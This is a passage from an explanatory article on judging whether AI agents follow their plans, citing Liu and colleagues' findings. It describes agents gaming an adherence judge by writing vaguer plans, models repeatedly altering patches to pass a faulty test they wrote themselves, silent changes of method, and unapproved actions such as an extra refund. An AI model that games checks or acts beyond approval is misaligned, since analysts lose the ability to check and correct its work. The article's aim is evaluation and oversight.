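The same problem could arise if a developer trained an agent to get high scores from an adherence judge. The agent could raise its score by writing vaguer plans. "Analyse the payments" is easier to comply with than "Add up the value of fraudulent payments", but it gives the analyst much less to check. Liu and colleagues advise against maximising compliance and suggest using it to detect harmful departures from the plan during a run.

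Whatever the model writes in its plan or its reasoning, the calls, their arguments and their results remain available for checking.

### When an agent should depart from its plan

Low adherence can mean that the agent corrected a mistake in its plan. For example, it might plan to count payments, then learn from the handbook that it should add up their amounts in euros instead.

In the bug-fixing runs, too, each model failed to fix some bugs with the standard plan but fixed them without a plan. Liu and colleagues still found between 4 and 16 such bugs per model after allowing for chance variation between runs. In the cases they examined, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the models may have seen some of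 these solutions in training.

Models can also follow bad guidance too readily. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which users gave plausible but wrong advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

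An evaluator should therefore distinguish departures from the plan that the agent explains from those it doesn't. In the card question, the agent could write, "The handbook measures fraud by value, so I will add up euros instead of counting payments," before it makes the new calls. An adherence judge that uses the revised plan would accept the change, and the analyst can check the reason against the handbook. If the agent changes its method without saying so, the analyst still has the old plan and may misunderstand the answer.

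If a person approved the plan because the agent would change something, explaining a departure from it isn't enough. The developer can let the agent revise steps that only read or calculate, but require new approval for any data change or message that wasn't in the plan. For example, if the approved plan includes refunds for three payments and the agent finds a fourth suspicious one, the application should show the analyst the revised list before it issues the extra refund.
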